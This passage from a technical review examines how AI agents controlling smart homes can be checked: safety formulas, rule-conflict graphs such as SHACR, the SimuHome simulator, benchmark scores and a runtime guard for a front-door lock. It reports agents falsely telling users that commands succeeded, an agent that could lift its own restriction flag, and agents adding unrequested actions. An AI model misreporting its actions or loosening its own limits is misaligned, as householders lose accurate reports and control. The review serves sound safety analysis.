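The formula G(nobody_home → window_closed) mentions neither rules nor agents, so it applies to an agent's commands without any change. A proof that the home satisfies the property is harder to reuse, because it covers only the events in the model. The effect of adding an agent follows from how these tools model a home, and is an inference rather than a test result. Suppose the example home starts with its window closed and has two rules:

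- At eight, if somebody is home, open the window.
- When the last resident leaves, close the window.

Soteria takes its transitions from the apps' code, so we can assume a model in which only these two rules move the window. The window opens only while somebody is home, and it closes when the last person leaves. No path leads to an open window in an empty house, so the checker reports that the property holds.

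The home may also have an agent that is allowed to open the window in any state. The residents leave at nine and the window closes. At eleven, one of them messages the agent from work and asks it to air the flat. The agent opens the window while nobody is home, which violates the property. The model checker would find this path once the model included the agent's command. Both rules still work as before, but neither responds when the window opens.

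AutoTap's model handles an agent's commands better because it already allows the window to open at any time. Zhang, He and colleagues point out that somebody might open a window by hand, or another rule might open it. An agent could also open it, and if the house were empty, AutoTap's rule for that event would close it again.

AutoTap, however, guarantees only that the home corrects the violation after it happens. The window still opens in the empty house, but AutoTap disregards this because a rule immediately closes it. Actions also take effect at once in AutoTap's model, whereas a real motor needs time to open a window and more time to close it. An agent could keep reopening the window without ever breaking the property as AutoTap interprets it.

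A trigger-action rule runs only after the window has opened, so it cannot remove the agent's transition into the unsafe state from the model. If "never" has to include the moments before the rule runs, something must remove that transition by blocking the command when the agent issues it. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest something similar for some cases, using rules that disable an action under certain conditions.

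Correcting the violation afterwards may be enough for an open window, which lets in some cold air, but it is a poor safeguard for an unlocked front door, because someone outside can walk in before a rule locks it again.

Blocking commands prevents only one of the two transitions into the unsafe state, so the example home still needs the rule that closes the window when the last resident leaves.

That rule also has to remain in place. An agent that can edit rules might delete it while tidying up, and the proof would then no longer apply to the home. The platform would therefore have to repeat the check after every change to the rules. This seems practical, since Soteria took about 17 seconds to build the model of an app with 180 states and milliseconds to test a property.

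IoTGuard blocks actions before they happen, but only those from apps that contain its extra code. An agent that sends commands straight to the platform would presumably bypass it, unless the agent's tools included the same check. *MAVERICK* (Mazhar, 2023) addresses a similar gap with a mediator that doesn't depend on the installed apps. It enforces policies on commands from outside services too, and corrects unsafe states that people cause by operating devices by hand.

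### Translating a wish into a formula

Most householders won't write temporal logic, and some won't want to fill in templates. A language model could translate their wishes instead, but a wrong formula is hard for them to notice. Suppose somebody tells the agent, "Don't leave the window open when we're out." A model might plausibly produce any of these formulas:

- State version: G(nobody_home → window_closed). The window is closed whenever nobody is home.
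- Event version: ¬F(nobody_home ∧ X @window_opens). The window never opens while nobody is home.
- Eventual version: G(@last_leaves → F window_closed). After the last resident leaves, the window is closed at some point.

All three are valid formulas, so a check of their form would accept them. They differ when applied to particular days:

| What happens | State version | Event version | Eventual version |
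|---|---|---|---|
| The family opens the window at breakfast, leaves it open all day and closes it on returning | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The family leaves with the window closed, and the agent opens it from noon until one | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |
| The family opens the window at breakfast and closes it before leaving | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Only the state version rejects both days on which the window was open in an empty house. Once someone decides how each day should be judged, they can see which alternatives are wrong.

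*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses examples in this way to check translations of office manuals, such as company travel rules. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and other constraints. Another reads the manual, writes sample sequences of actions, and labels each one as compliant or not. Ordinary code then applies the translation to every sample and reports any result that differs from the label. The translating model either revises the translation or disputes the label, and a third model settles any remaining disagreement. The process stops when the results match or after a fixed number of rounds.

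Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove the translation correct. The samples may omit the case that matters, or the models may all make the same mistake, such as taking "we" to mean only the speaker. To find that error, someone who knows what the speaker meant has to judge at least some of the samples.

Another possibility is to explain the formula to the householder. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 engineering requirements to translate, and paired the formulas with explanations that the models wrote for people without training in logic. They also discuss drawing formulas as timelines. But an explanation helps only if it matches the formula, and a model that wrote the event version by mistake might well explain the state version.

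AutoTap's templates offer a way to avoid this problem. The agent could choose a template and fill in its gaps instead of writing a formula, and AutoTap's fixed table would produce the formula. The householder would see a sentence that matches exactly what the software checks. The agent could still choose the wrong template, but the householder could see the mistake in the words "is opened" instead of "is open". The templates don't cover every wish, though they covered nearly all of those in the survey.

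Even an accurate translation can be stricter than the wish. The survey asked for statements that should hold at all times "with only occasional exceptions, if any", but G allows no exceptions. The resident who asks from work for the flat to be aired may want one. The household could allow for this by adding a state to the property:

G((nobody_home ∧ ¬airing_allowed) → window_closed)

A resident could then turn on airing_allowed for an hour, during which the window could stay open in the empty flat. The agent must not be able to turn on airing_allowed itself, or it could lift the restriction whenever it was about to open the window.

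## Effects that pass through air, wiring and sensors

A household can state the right safety property and still miss the way it breaks, because one of the steps appears in no rule. Suppose a family wants the front door locked whenever nobody is home. Its platform has three rules, two of which use a flag, a yes-or-no value that the platform stores:

- At eleven every morning, start the robot vacuum.
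- When the hall sensor detects motion, turn on the "somebody present" flag.
- When the flag turns on, if it is daytime, unlock the front door.

At eleven, while the family is out, the vacuum drives through the hall. The sensor detects motion, the flag turns on, and the third rule unlocks the door of the empty flat. The residents' phones still show that nobody is home, but the third rule doesn't check them. *SHACR* uses this as its main example and describes a system of the same name for finding such chains in advance.

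In its other example, one rule switches a smart plug off at night to save energy, and another starts a security camera when the household is away. The camera gets its power through that plug, so it stops filming on the first night of a holiday. The first rule makes the second useless, although neither triggers the other and neither refers to the wiring.

### A graph that includes the home

Like iRuler, SHACR stores the home as a graph, but its graph includes rooms and devices as well as triggers, conditions and actions. Each device has capabilities, which are the things it can do, and states, which the platform can read. Each room can have environmental variables such as temperature, humidity, light and smoke.

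Most of the arrows describe the layout of the home or the parts of a rule. The most important ones, labelled AFFECTS, lead from a capability to whatever it changes. One leads from the vacuum's cleaning to the hall sensor's "motion" state, and another from the plug's power to the camera's power. In the vacuum example, an AFFECTS arrow supplies the only step missing from the rules:

| Step | Where the graph gets it |
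|---|---|
| At eleven, the vacuum starts | First rule |
| The moving vacuum sets off the hall sensor | AFFECTS arrow |
| The motion turns on the flag | Second rule |
| The flag unlocks the door | Third rule |

SHACR searches the graph for three types of conflict, each with its own pattern. It uses "conflict" broadly, since the second type and much of the third are chains.

| SHACR's name | Pattern | Example |
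|---|---|---|
| Logical | Two rules give the same device state different values | One rule runs the air conditioner while another switches it off |
| Semantic | One rule changes an environmental variable that another rule reads | A heater warms the room until a second rule opens the window, which cools the room and brings the heater back on |
| Physical | A longer path through devices, states and variables joins two rules, and together they break a safety property | The vacuum and the door, or the plug and the camera |

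The semantic pattern can be written as a path:

r₁ → a₁ → c ⇒ e ← t₂ ← r₂

The first rule, r₁, has an action a₁ that uses a capability c. The double arrow, AFFECTS, links c to the environmental variable e. The second rule, r₂, has a trigger or condition t₂ that reads e. A search follows the arrows forward from r₁ to e, then backward to every rule that reads e.

A matching path isn't always a fault, because people set up some chains on purpose. The definition therefore also requires the second rule's run to be unwanted, which the graph can't show. The logical pattern is described as covering only rules that apply in overlapping circumstances, but its printed formula omits this requirement. The formula would therefore also match two rules that turn a grow light on below 200 lux and off above 800, although they never compete.

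### Scan, explain, repair, validate

Ordinary code could search for these paths, but SHACR gives the job to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version used database queries to compare rules that operate the same device, and it found only logical conflicts. The researchers call the final version deterministic graph traversal, which is misleading, since the model reads part of the graph and decides what conflicts. It works in four steps:

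1. Scan: two queries fetch a flat's rules, devices and recorded effects. The model lists the pairs of rules that conflict and gives each pair a type.
2. Explain: the model describes in plain language how one rule interferes with the other.
3. Repair: the model proposes a change from a permitted list, such as adding a condition or changing a trigger. It may not delete rules or invent devices, and a person has to approve the change.
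4. Validate: a query checks whether the conflict remains. If it does, the model proposes another repair.

An obvious repair for the vacuum problem is to add the condition "the vacuum is docked" to the unlocking rule. The door then stays locked during cleaning, though a cat in the hall could still trigger the rule. A condition that checks the residents' phones would prevent both problems.

The last step is weak for this kind of fault because the validation query checks for contradictory actions on a shared device, and the vacuum rule and the unlocking rule share no device. As described, the query would find no contradiction even before the repair, so it would also pass a repair that achieved nothing. The repair also changes only SHACR's graph. The paper describes no step that updates the rule on the platform that runs it, so somebody has to update it separately or the door will still unlock.

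### The test on 203 rules

The researchers tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 flats of a simulated building. They took the rules from public collections and the SmartThings and Home Assistant documentation, and adapted some to fit the graph. They labelled 88 of the rules as part of a conflict.

They scored each method with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged rules that really conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting rules that the method flags. The formula is

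F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so a method scores well only if both are high. With the graph, the model flagged 90 rules, of which 70 really conflicted, a precision of 0.78. Those 70 were out of 88 to be found, a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.79.

| Method | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | Sound rules flagged, of 115 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
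| The same, with seven worked examples | 53 | 19 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule text only | 56 | 24 | 0.67 |
| SHACR (Claude Sonnet 4 with the graph) | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| SHACR with three worked examples | 79 | 20 | 0.84 |
| SHACR with seven worked examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |
| IoTC², an older checker without a language model | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |

The graph helped a great deal because without it the model had only the text of the rules, which doesn't include what powers the camera. The comparison shows that the missing facts matter, but a plain list of them might have worked as well as a graph, and the researchers didn't try that.

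The score of 0.95 is harder to trust. Three of the seven examples were conflicts and four were harmless pairs, which the researchers chose to match the kinds of false alarm SHACR had been raising. All 20 false alarms then disappeared, but the researchers think this perfect precision is probably too optimistic for real homes.

Results also varied by type of conflict. Without worked examples, SHACR found 34 of the 38 logical conflicts but only 16 of the 31 semantic ones. It found 20 physical conflicts and missed six, a total of 26, although the description of the test set lists 19. IoTC², which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, found essentially all the logical conflicts but no semantic or physical ones. The researchers suggest using the model only for those two types and leaving logical conflicts to a conventional checker, which fits the results of Quantrill and colleagues.

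The test set limits what these figures can predict. The paper doesn't explain who decided which rules conflicted, or whether a second person agreed. The flats have fewer than three rules each on average, and 43 per cent of the rules conflict, which seems high for a real home. If only five rules in a hundred conflicted and the error rates stayed the same, SHACR without examples would find four of the five and raise about 17 false alarms.

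The researchers also built the flats and filled in the AFFECTS arrows themselves, so the graph probably contained most of the effects behind the conflicts they had labelled. A graph of a real home would lack some of these effects.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A language model could also watch the home without any graph and report when something looks wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 4,400 samples, half normal and half faulty. Some samples are snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, and others are sequences of up to 4,732 state changes. The normal samples came from recordings of real homes and from scenes written by GPT-5. The faulty ones are normal samples edited so that, for instance, the heater and the air conditioner run in the same room, or a tap stays on for hours. Another kind of fault is an entrance left unlocked while everyone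 is away, as in the example of the vacuum leaving the flat.

On snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1, 0.79, but it raised false alarms for 30 per cent of the normal homes. GPT-5 had almost the same F1 and raised false alarms for only 5.5 per cent of them, but it missed 31 per cent of the faults.

The models did worse on sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, 0.68, but it flagged 78 per cent of the normal samples as faulty. Half the samples are faulty, so a program that called every sample faulty would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

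Models that detected a fault often named the wrong devices. Zou and colleagues measured the overlap between the devices a model named and the ones responsible, where 1 is a perfect match. The best average was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. Worked examples raised the average F1 here too, to 0.81 on snapshots and 0.71 on sequences, but that trial had only 50 samples of each.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better, but greater ability won't supply missing facts. If the model's input shows a plug switched off and a camera offline, the model still has to guess that the plug powers the camera. Ordinary code can check exactly whether a door is unlocked in an empty home, so that check doesn't need a model. A model is more useful for faults that nobody thought to write down, such as a humidifier that runs while the air gets drier.

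### Finding out which effects are real

Researchers looked for physical chains well before SHACR. IoTMon, presented in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018), found 162 possible chains through the surroundings among 185 official SmartThings apps and rated 37 of them highly risky. In *Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2021), Huang, Dong and Bouguettaya had already used a knowledge graph to link household services to the surroundings they affect.

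IoTMon worked from the descriptions of apps, so it couldn't tell whether a heater and a thermometer were in the same room. Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021), in *IOTSAFE*, dealt with this by switching on real devices and watching which sensors responded. In a three-room flat with 21 apps, analysis of the descriptions predicted 130 physical links. The tests found 39, and 17 of those were not among the predictions, which leaves only 22 correct predictions out of 130. (The paper counts 91 false predictions, which would be right only if the analysis had predicted all 39.)

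Descriptions miss, for example, the vacuum's effect on a motion sensor, because the vacuum's app describes only cleaning. Ding and colleagues used this link in an example much like SHACR's. A household doesn't allow the window to open while nobody is home, but the vacuum sets off the motion sensor, a rule switches the home to "Stay" mode, and the window can then open in an empty house.

Testing is slow because many thermometers report only every 8 or 15 minutes. The three-room flat took two hours to test. Locks and other risky devices are unsuitable for automatic tests, so IoTSafe learns their effects from daily use.

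A later tool, IoTSeer, works out physical behaviour from the apps' source code and checks combinations of apps against policies. Ozmen (2024) reports that it found 16 violations in a real home with 14 controllable devices and 39 apps.

SHACR fills in its AFFECTS arrows from device documentation and the text of the rules. Documentation can show that a heater warms the air, but not which plug powers the camera.

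A language model could supply some of the general knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services*, asked GPT-4 to match the descriptions of 60 apps to six channels, including temperature, light and sound. It was right 93.3 per cent of the time when the scoring excluded the effects of doors and windows, and 83.3 per cent when it included them. It identified main effects well but did poorly on side effects, such as the noise of an air conditioner. The vacuum's effect on the motion sensor is also a side effect. Models newer than GPT-4 may well predict that vacuums set off motion sensors, but general knowledge doesn't include which rooms a particular vacuum visits.

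### Following a single command

An AFFECTS arrow holds whatever started the device. A rule's action and an agent's command use the same capability, so the path for a command is the earlier one without the first rule:

c ⇒ e ← t₂ ← r₂

Here e can also be the state of a sensor, and the search can continue from the second rule's action. This follows from how the graph works, but SHACR's test included no commands.

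Suppose a resident at work tells the agent to vacuum the hall. The checker follows the arrow from vacuuming to the hall sensor, then the two rules from the sensor to the lock, and can warn the resident before the vacuum moves. A block on unlocking doors, like Google's, wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent only starts the vacuum and a stored rule unlocks the door.

An agent asked to save energy while everyone is out might switch off a plug that seems to have no purpose but powers the camera. The search is shorter in this case because a single arrow leads from the plug to the camera, and no second rule is involved. To flag the problem, the checker also needs a property such as "the camera has power whenever nobody is home".

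The search needn't delay the command. A checker could work out the effects of every possible command in advance, as Chi and colleagues do in IoTMediator, and look up the result when the agent acts. It would have to repeat the work whenever a rule or device changes.

But commands are often more specific than the recorded effects. "Vacuum the bedroom" and "vacuum the hall" use the same capability, but only one may take the vacuum past the sensor. An arrow from the heater to the temperature doesn't show how much the room warms or how long it takes. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, the room still reached 84°F after the heating went off at 82.4°F. A checker must warn about every command that might have such an effect, unless it supplements the arrows with a physical model like those in simulators.

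The graph can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If somebody moves the camera to another plug, the checker will warn about the old plug and allow the agent to switch off the new one. IoTSafe handles a moved device by learning its effects again, which works if the system registers the move. Code could also detect that a camera goes offline whenever a certain plug switches off and suggest a new arrow in the graph, but the camera would have to lose power at least once first.

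A checker can check some properties without the arrow. Its model can let motion occur at any time, just as AutoTap's model lets the window open at any time. If motion can occur in an empty flat, the search will find that the second and third rules unlock the door, whether the vacuum or a cat set off the sensor. The modeller only has to avoid assuming that motion means somebody is home.

This doesn't work for the camera. If the camera can lose power at any time in the model, the property fails whatever the rules and the agent do, and the result doesn't show that the plug is responsible. To protect the camera from the agent, somebody has to record which plug it uses.

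## Simulating an agent's actions before they run, and checking the result

A simulator can estimate how warm a room will be at seven o'clock by running a virtual copy of the home forward from its present state. A recorded link from the heater to the room temperature isn't enough to work this out. The same run can show whether each command in an agent's plan would work. *SimuHome*, published in September 2025 and later revised, describes a simulator built to test agents in this way.

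### How SimuHome models a home

SimuHome moves time forward in steps of 0.1 seconds. In each step it advances devices that run through a cycle, such as washing machines, then updates the conditions in each room, then starts any scheduled commands that are due. It can run at ordinary speed or jump ahead, so testers can check an evening schedule without waiting for the evening. The same starting state and commands always give the same result, which makes it fair to compare agents.

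Each room has a temperature, a light level, a humidity and a level of dust in the air. Apart from light, each of these changes in two stages. The simulator adds up the effects of all the active devices, then moves the result slightly towards the room's baseline, the value the room settles at when no device is affecting it:

x′ = x + Σ Δxᵢ

x_new = x′ + α × Δt × (b − x′)

Here x is the current value, Δxᵢ is the effect of device i in one step, b is the baseline and Δt is 0.1 seconds. The constant α sets how fast the value returns to the baseline. Device effects add up, so two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. With the default constants and no devices running, temperature gets halfway back to its baseline in about 58 minutes, humidity in about 69 seconds and dust in about 7 seconds.

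Light changes immediately. Each lamp adds at most 500 lux to the daylight, so an ordinary lamp and a dimmable one at half brightness together add 750 lux.

The simulator also enforces dependencies between commands. For example, an agent has to turn a fan on before it can set the speed. The devices and their commands follow Matter, an industry standard for smart-home equipment. SimuHome has 17 types of device, but no locks, motion sensors, cameras or windows that open. Of the six devices in the example home, only the vacuum and the heater have a counterpart in SimuHome.

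Agents can schedule commands for a clock time, but they can't store rules. To turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, an agent reads how many minutes the dishwasher has left and schedules the lights to turn off after that many minutes. If somebody pauses the dishwasher for ten minutes, the lights still go off at the original time, whereas a rule triggered by the end of the cycle would turn them off when the dishwasher finished.

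### What the agents got right

The test has 600 episodes, 50 in each of twelve categories. The categories are six types of request, each in a possible and an impossible version. For possible requests that change something, the simulator compares the final state of the home with the intended one, first jumping ahead in time if the agent scheduled the action. The agent must also have looked up the devices in the room, so a lucky guess doesn't count. A language model judges the answers to questions and the responses to impossible requests.

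The researchers tested 18 agents, all built on models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives success rates for two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. Only GPT-5.1 reasons at length before it acts.

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible | Seconds per possible request, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 | 8 and 36 |
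| Vague complaint ("It feels sticky") | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 | 24 and 109 |
| Plain control | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 23 and 79 |
| Action at a set time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 | 27 and 121 |
| Action timed by another device's cycle | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 | 29 and 135 |
| Several devices coordinated | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 | 30 and 113 |

GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 18 agents on each of the three kinds of feasible scheduling request. On plain control, it scored only two points higher than GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Maverick, also from 2025, scored 88 on that task.

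The researchers consider GPT-5.1 too slow for use in a home. A two-minute wait is clearly too long for a lamp, but it matters much less when somebody asks in the afternoon for the dryer to start in the evening.

Requests are impossible for one of three reasons: the device doesn't exist, the devices are already doing all they can, or the times contradict each other. In one example of contradictory times, the user says "It's 6 p.m. now, right?" and asks for a light at 6:05, but it isn't 6 p.m. GPT-4.1 failed 44 of the 50 impossible requests for an action at a set time, and in 40 of those it didn't notice the contradiction.

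With vague complaints, GPT-4.1 usually noticed the problem but responded unhelpfully. When it had to warm a kitchen without a heat pump, it switched on the one in the living room. Neither catalogue of rule errors covers requests for nonexistent devices, presumably because people choose devices from a menu in a rule editor. Code can easily reject a command to a device that isn't on the list, but it would accept the command to the living-room heat pump unless it also compared the device's room with the room in the request.

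### Scores from 2026

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulator, giving them spoken requests together with pictures and sounds of the room. When the speaker named the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the goal in 81.0 per cent of episodes, against 80.5 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82.1 per cent for people doing the same task. These averages from September 2026 combine questions, control, scheduling and vague complaints, so they don't show whether scheduling has improved. People failed about as often as the models, which suggests that the remaining failures aren't all due to weak models. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the goal in only 57.3 per cent of episodes with requests such as "Turn off the AC in my room", where the agent had to recognise the speaker.

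*SMH-Bench* does separate scheduling from plain control, though in a different simulator and with stored rules included. In its results from June 2026, agents explored the home through tools:

| Model | Plain control | Scheduling and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-5.4 did better on scheduling and rules, scoring 65.3 per cent, when it received a full description of the home and answered in one step, but none of the 13 models exceeded 70.7 per cent in either setting. Models released since June may do better, but the gap that SimuHome found in 2025 remained in mid-2026.

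### A scheduled command that fails unnoticed

In one of SimuHome's sample requests, a user sorting laundry wants the bathroom fan on at 30 per cent in nine minutes and at 40 per cent seven minutes after that. Suppose the request arrives at ten o'clock with the fan off, and the agent sets the fan's speed without turning it on, which is one of the errors the researchers list.

| Time | Command | Result |
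|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Schedule both speed settings | The simulator confirms the schedule, and the agent tells the resident that the fan is taken care of |
| 10:09 | Set the speed to 30 per cent | The command fails because the fan is off, and the agent receives no error |
| 10:16 | Set the speed to 40 per cent | The same |

If the agent had sent the speed setting as a direct command, it would have received an error message and could then have turned the fan on. Agents depend heavily on such messages. In plain control, more than 40 per cent of successful episodes included at least one invalid call that the agent then corrected.

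Of GPT-4.1's 85 failures on feasible scheduling requests, 34 were errors in operating devices, such as missing steps, and 21 were errors in working out times. Much of the difficulty with scheduling may therefore come from the lack of feedback rather than from arithmetic.

According to *SimuHome*, the simulator accepts schedules without checking them because real platforms do the same. A device's state can change before the command runs, so nobody can be sure in advance that it will work. This is a good reason not to promise success, but it doesn't explain why the agent gets no message at 10:09, after the command has failed.

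The researchers tested whether agents could find such failures themselves. The simulator prompted GPT-4.1 to review its schedule every five minutes and again after the commands had run, without revealing whether they had worked. GPT-4.1 repaired 7 of the 85 failures. In another test, a simulated user told it that the device wasn't in the expected state, and it repaired 52.

The researchers call the second test unrealistic because the simulator had access to what the user wanted. An ordinary platform has only what the agent scheduled. It can use that to detect that the fan is off when its speed should be 30 per cent, but not that the agent scheduled the wrong fan. Feedback from a real platform would therefore probably lead to fewer than 52 repairs.

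*SimuHome* also proposes that agents rehearse a plan in the simulator before carrying it out, but it reports no test of this. A rehearsal would reveal the fault in the fan schedule within moments if software returned the failed commands to the agent as errors. Letting the agent inspect the simulated home and judge the result itself would be risky, because GPT-4.1 rarely recognised its failures when it did this after the real run.

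### Ten policies and six years of weather

Even if every command in a rehearsal works, the outcome can violate one of the household's safety properties. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated home for such violations using a form of fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to see what makes it fail.

They wrote ten household policies in metric temporal logic. This resembles the linear temporal logic that AutoTap uses, but its operators can carry time limits, so "eventually" can become "within 60 seconds". The policies themselves need only "always", written □ instead of G. One of them is almost the property from the example home:

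□(home mode is away → window is closed)

The simulated home is a single room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier and a window. The outdoor conditions come from weather recorded from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model receives the time, the sensor readings and the state of each device, and chooses new settings. A checker tests the policies every minute.

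The checker calculates how far the home is from breaking a policy. For the policy that humidity must stay between 30 and 80 per cent while somebody is home, it combines three numbers:

- P₁ is 1 if somebody is home and −1 if not.
- P₂ = (humidity − 80) ÷ humidity, which is positive when the air is too damp.
- P₃ = (30 − humidity) ÷ 30, which is positive when the air is too dry.

The score is −min(P₁, max(P₂, P₃)), and a negative score means the home has broken the policy. With somebody home and humidity at 90 per cent, P₂ is 0.11 and P₃ is −2, so the score is −0.11. At 50 per cent humidity, the score is 0.6. At 78 per cent it is 0.03, which still passes but could serve as a warning.

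Without a language model, the home broke four of the policies, all about heating, ventilation, temperature or humidity. Most of these violations happened on colder days, so a simulation of one week in July could easily have missed them. With a model choosing the settings, the home broke every policy more often. The window policy and the two that set ranges for temperature and humidity did worst.

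Li and colleagues use the models to imitate residents and treat the extra violations as a sign of realistic, unpredictable human behaviour. They don't compare the models' choices with those of real people, so some of the violations may be the models' mistakes. The instructions could easily cause one such mistake, because 1 means on for most devices but closed for the window. The models (two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2) also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would break a policy. The method would work just as well with a newer agent.

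The list of policies also contains an error in translating words into a formula. One policy says in words that the heater should be off when the room is too warm and nobody is home, but its formula has "or" instead of "and". The formula therefore requires the heater to stay off in an empty house even in a hard frost, when the written policy would allow it to run.

### When the agent reports success and nothing has happened

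In early September 2026, Google's Gemini assistant stopped operating home devices from some smartwatches but kept reporting that it had carried out people's requests. McNeal (2026) reported in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* that dozens of people had described the fault. One said it affected all their devices, including lights, air conditioning and a vacuum. The same requests worked from phones and smart speakers, so the cause may have been the connection between the watch and the home rather than the language model.

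None of the 13 classes of rule error covers this. They concern what an instruction contains, when it runs and what it sets off, on the assumption that an action reaches the device once it runs. The closest class is a missing action, but that means the author left something out, and these people asked for exactly what they wanted. Stored rules also don't normally produce a success report that could be false. A static check or a rehearsal wouldn't have helped, because the plan may have been correct.

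The fault is easy to detect afterwards by reading back the state of the device. Ordinary code can do this in three steps:

1. Before sending a command, it works out the state that the command should produce, such as "lamp on".
2. It sends the command and gives the device time to respond.
3. It reads the device's state and compares the two. If they differ, or if it can't read the state, it tells the householder that the action failed or that it couldn't confirm it.

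The agent should report success only after this comparison. *SMH-Bench* scores agents in much the same way. When an agent acts through tools, the test compares the state of the home before and after, and ignores any claim by the agent to have changed a device. It also checks that no other device has changed, which would catch the extra actions that agents tend to add. This second check is harder in a real home, where other people and rules also change devices.

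The wait in the second step matters because some devices change gradually. GPT-4.1 scored 44 on vague complaints in SimuHome partly because it set lamps to change brightness over two or three seconds, but the simulator read them immediately. When the researchers allowed three seconds, the score rose to 62. A motorised window would need a longer wait.

Reading back a device's state is also useful only if the device reported that state. If the platform just records the state it requested, the comparison will always succeed, even when the command failed. A correct reading shows only that the command took effect. If the agent switches off the plug that powers the camera, the plug will read "off" and the check will pass, even though the camera has lost power.

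The same check works for scheduled actions if the code repeats it when each command is due. In the bathroom, the check at 10:09 would show that the fan is still off, and the code could alert the agent or the resident.

*Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google said it had fixed the fault on watches. By then some drivers had a different problem: Gemini refused to control their homes from the car. This is annoying too, but a driver who hears a refusal knows that the air conditioning is still off and can turn it on some other way.

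### Rehearsing in the wrong home

Simulating an agent's actions shows what they would do in a model of the home, which always differs from the real home. How much the difference matters depends on which part of the model is wrong.

The simulation's rules for operating devices are its most reliable part, since they come from a published standard and seldom change. If a simulated fan rejects a speed setting while it is off, the real fan probably will too.

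Predictions about rooms are less reliable. *SimuHome* describes its equations as a simplified model for testing agents, not an accurate physical simulation. Suppose a bedroom would settle at 12°C without heating, and its heater adds 0.002°C a second. With the default constant for temperature, the equations predict that the room will warm from 12°C to 20°C in about 2.25 hours. An agent that simulated this could start the heater at 4:45 to have the room at 20°C by 7:00. If the real room loses heat 50% faster than the simulated one, it will be at about 18°C by 7:00 and will never get above 18.7°C.

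Simulator errors can also make a good plan fail in simulation. In SimuHome, half the dust that an air purifier has removed returns within seven seconds after the purifier is switched off. An agent that simulated cleaning the air for an hour and stopping just before guests arrived would wrongly conclude that the plan was useless.

Missing devices and effects are worse, because nothing in the rehearsal shows that they are missing. If an agent rehearses "vacuum the hall" in SimuHome, the vacuum cleans the floor and nothing else happens, because there is no motion sensor for it to set off and no door to unlock. Somebody would first have to add these, along with the stored rules and the kind of recorded physical effects that SHACR uses. *SimuHome* suggests such extensions, including windows that let in outside air and a breaker that trips when too many devices run at once.

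Even a perfect model of the house can't predict that a resident will come home early with a headache. Repeating the simulation just before a scheduled action would help if the resident were already back. The agent could also simulate several possible afternoons, but only a model checker would check every arrival and departure in its model.

Reading back the state can correct some of these errors over time. If the bedroom repeatedly falls short of the predicted temperature, software can adjust the constant for that room. It can't correct predictions about effects that no sensor measures.

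Agents can also be trained in simulators, which makes the simulators' errors harder to trace. *SimuHome* found that training models to imitate 204 successful runs did little to improve their scheduling, and suggested trial and error in a simulator instead. In June 2026, *HomeFlow* took this approach in another simulated home, rewarding a small model whenever the state of the home met the user's goals. The model then succeeded in 87.0 per cent of test tasks, compared with 85.8 per cent for the far larger GPT-5.5. But the test used the same simulator as the training, so part of that lead may come from familiarity with that simulator. If the simulator misrepresents real homes, the model may have learned its errors, and a rehearsal in the same simulator wouldn't reveal them.

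## Checking each action as it happens: the front-door lock

A runtime guard needs no forecast, unlike a simulation, but it depends on evidence such as sensor readings and stored permissions, which may be out of date or missing. Outdated or missing evidence hardly matters for a lamp, but a front door that unlocks because of an old reading could leave an empty house open to anyone outside.

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for this problem, Edge SkillGuard. It is meant for homes with several agents, where one operates the locks and the others send it requests. The researchers compared the guard with the simpler approach of writing the conditions into a model's instructions and relying on the model to follow them.

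### Seven conditions for unlocking the door

Two kinds of evidence bear on a request to unlock the front door. The first is a permission, which the home's main agent (the root agent) grants to another agent and records in a shared store. The second is a presence reading, which shows that a sensor recently detected a resident. Edge SkillGuard's policy for the door has seven conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A request that fails |
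|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The root agent granted the permission | Another agent granted it |
| Holder | The permission names the agent making the request | The cleaning agent uses the manager agent's permission |
| Scope | The permission covers unlocking the front door | It covers only locking the door |
| Version | The permission carries the current version number of the shared state | The number has changed since the root agent granted the permission |
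| Source | The presence reading came from a phone, the camera or the door button | It came from a motion sensor |
| Age | The reading is less than 30 seconds old | It is 31 seconds old |
| Mode | The home is not in vacation or lockdown mode | The family has set vacation mode |

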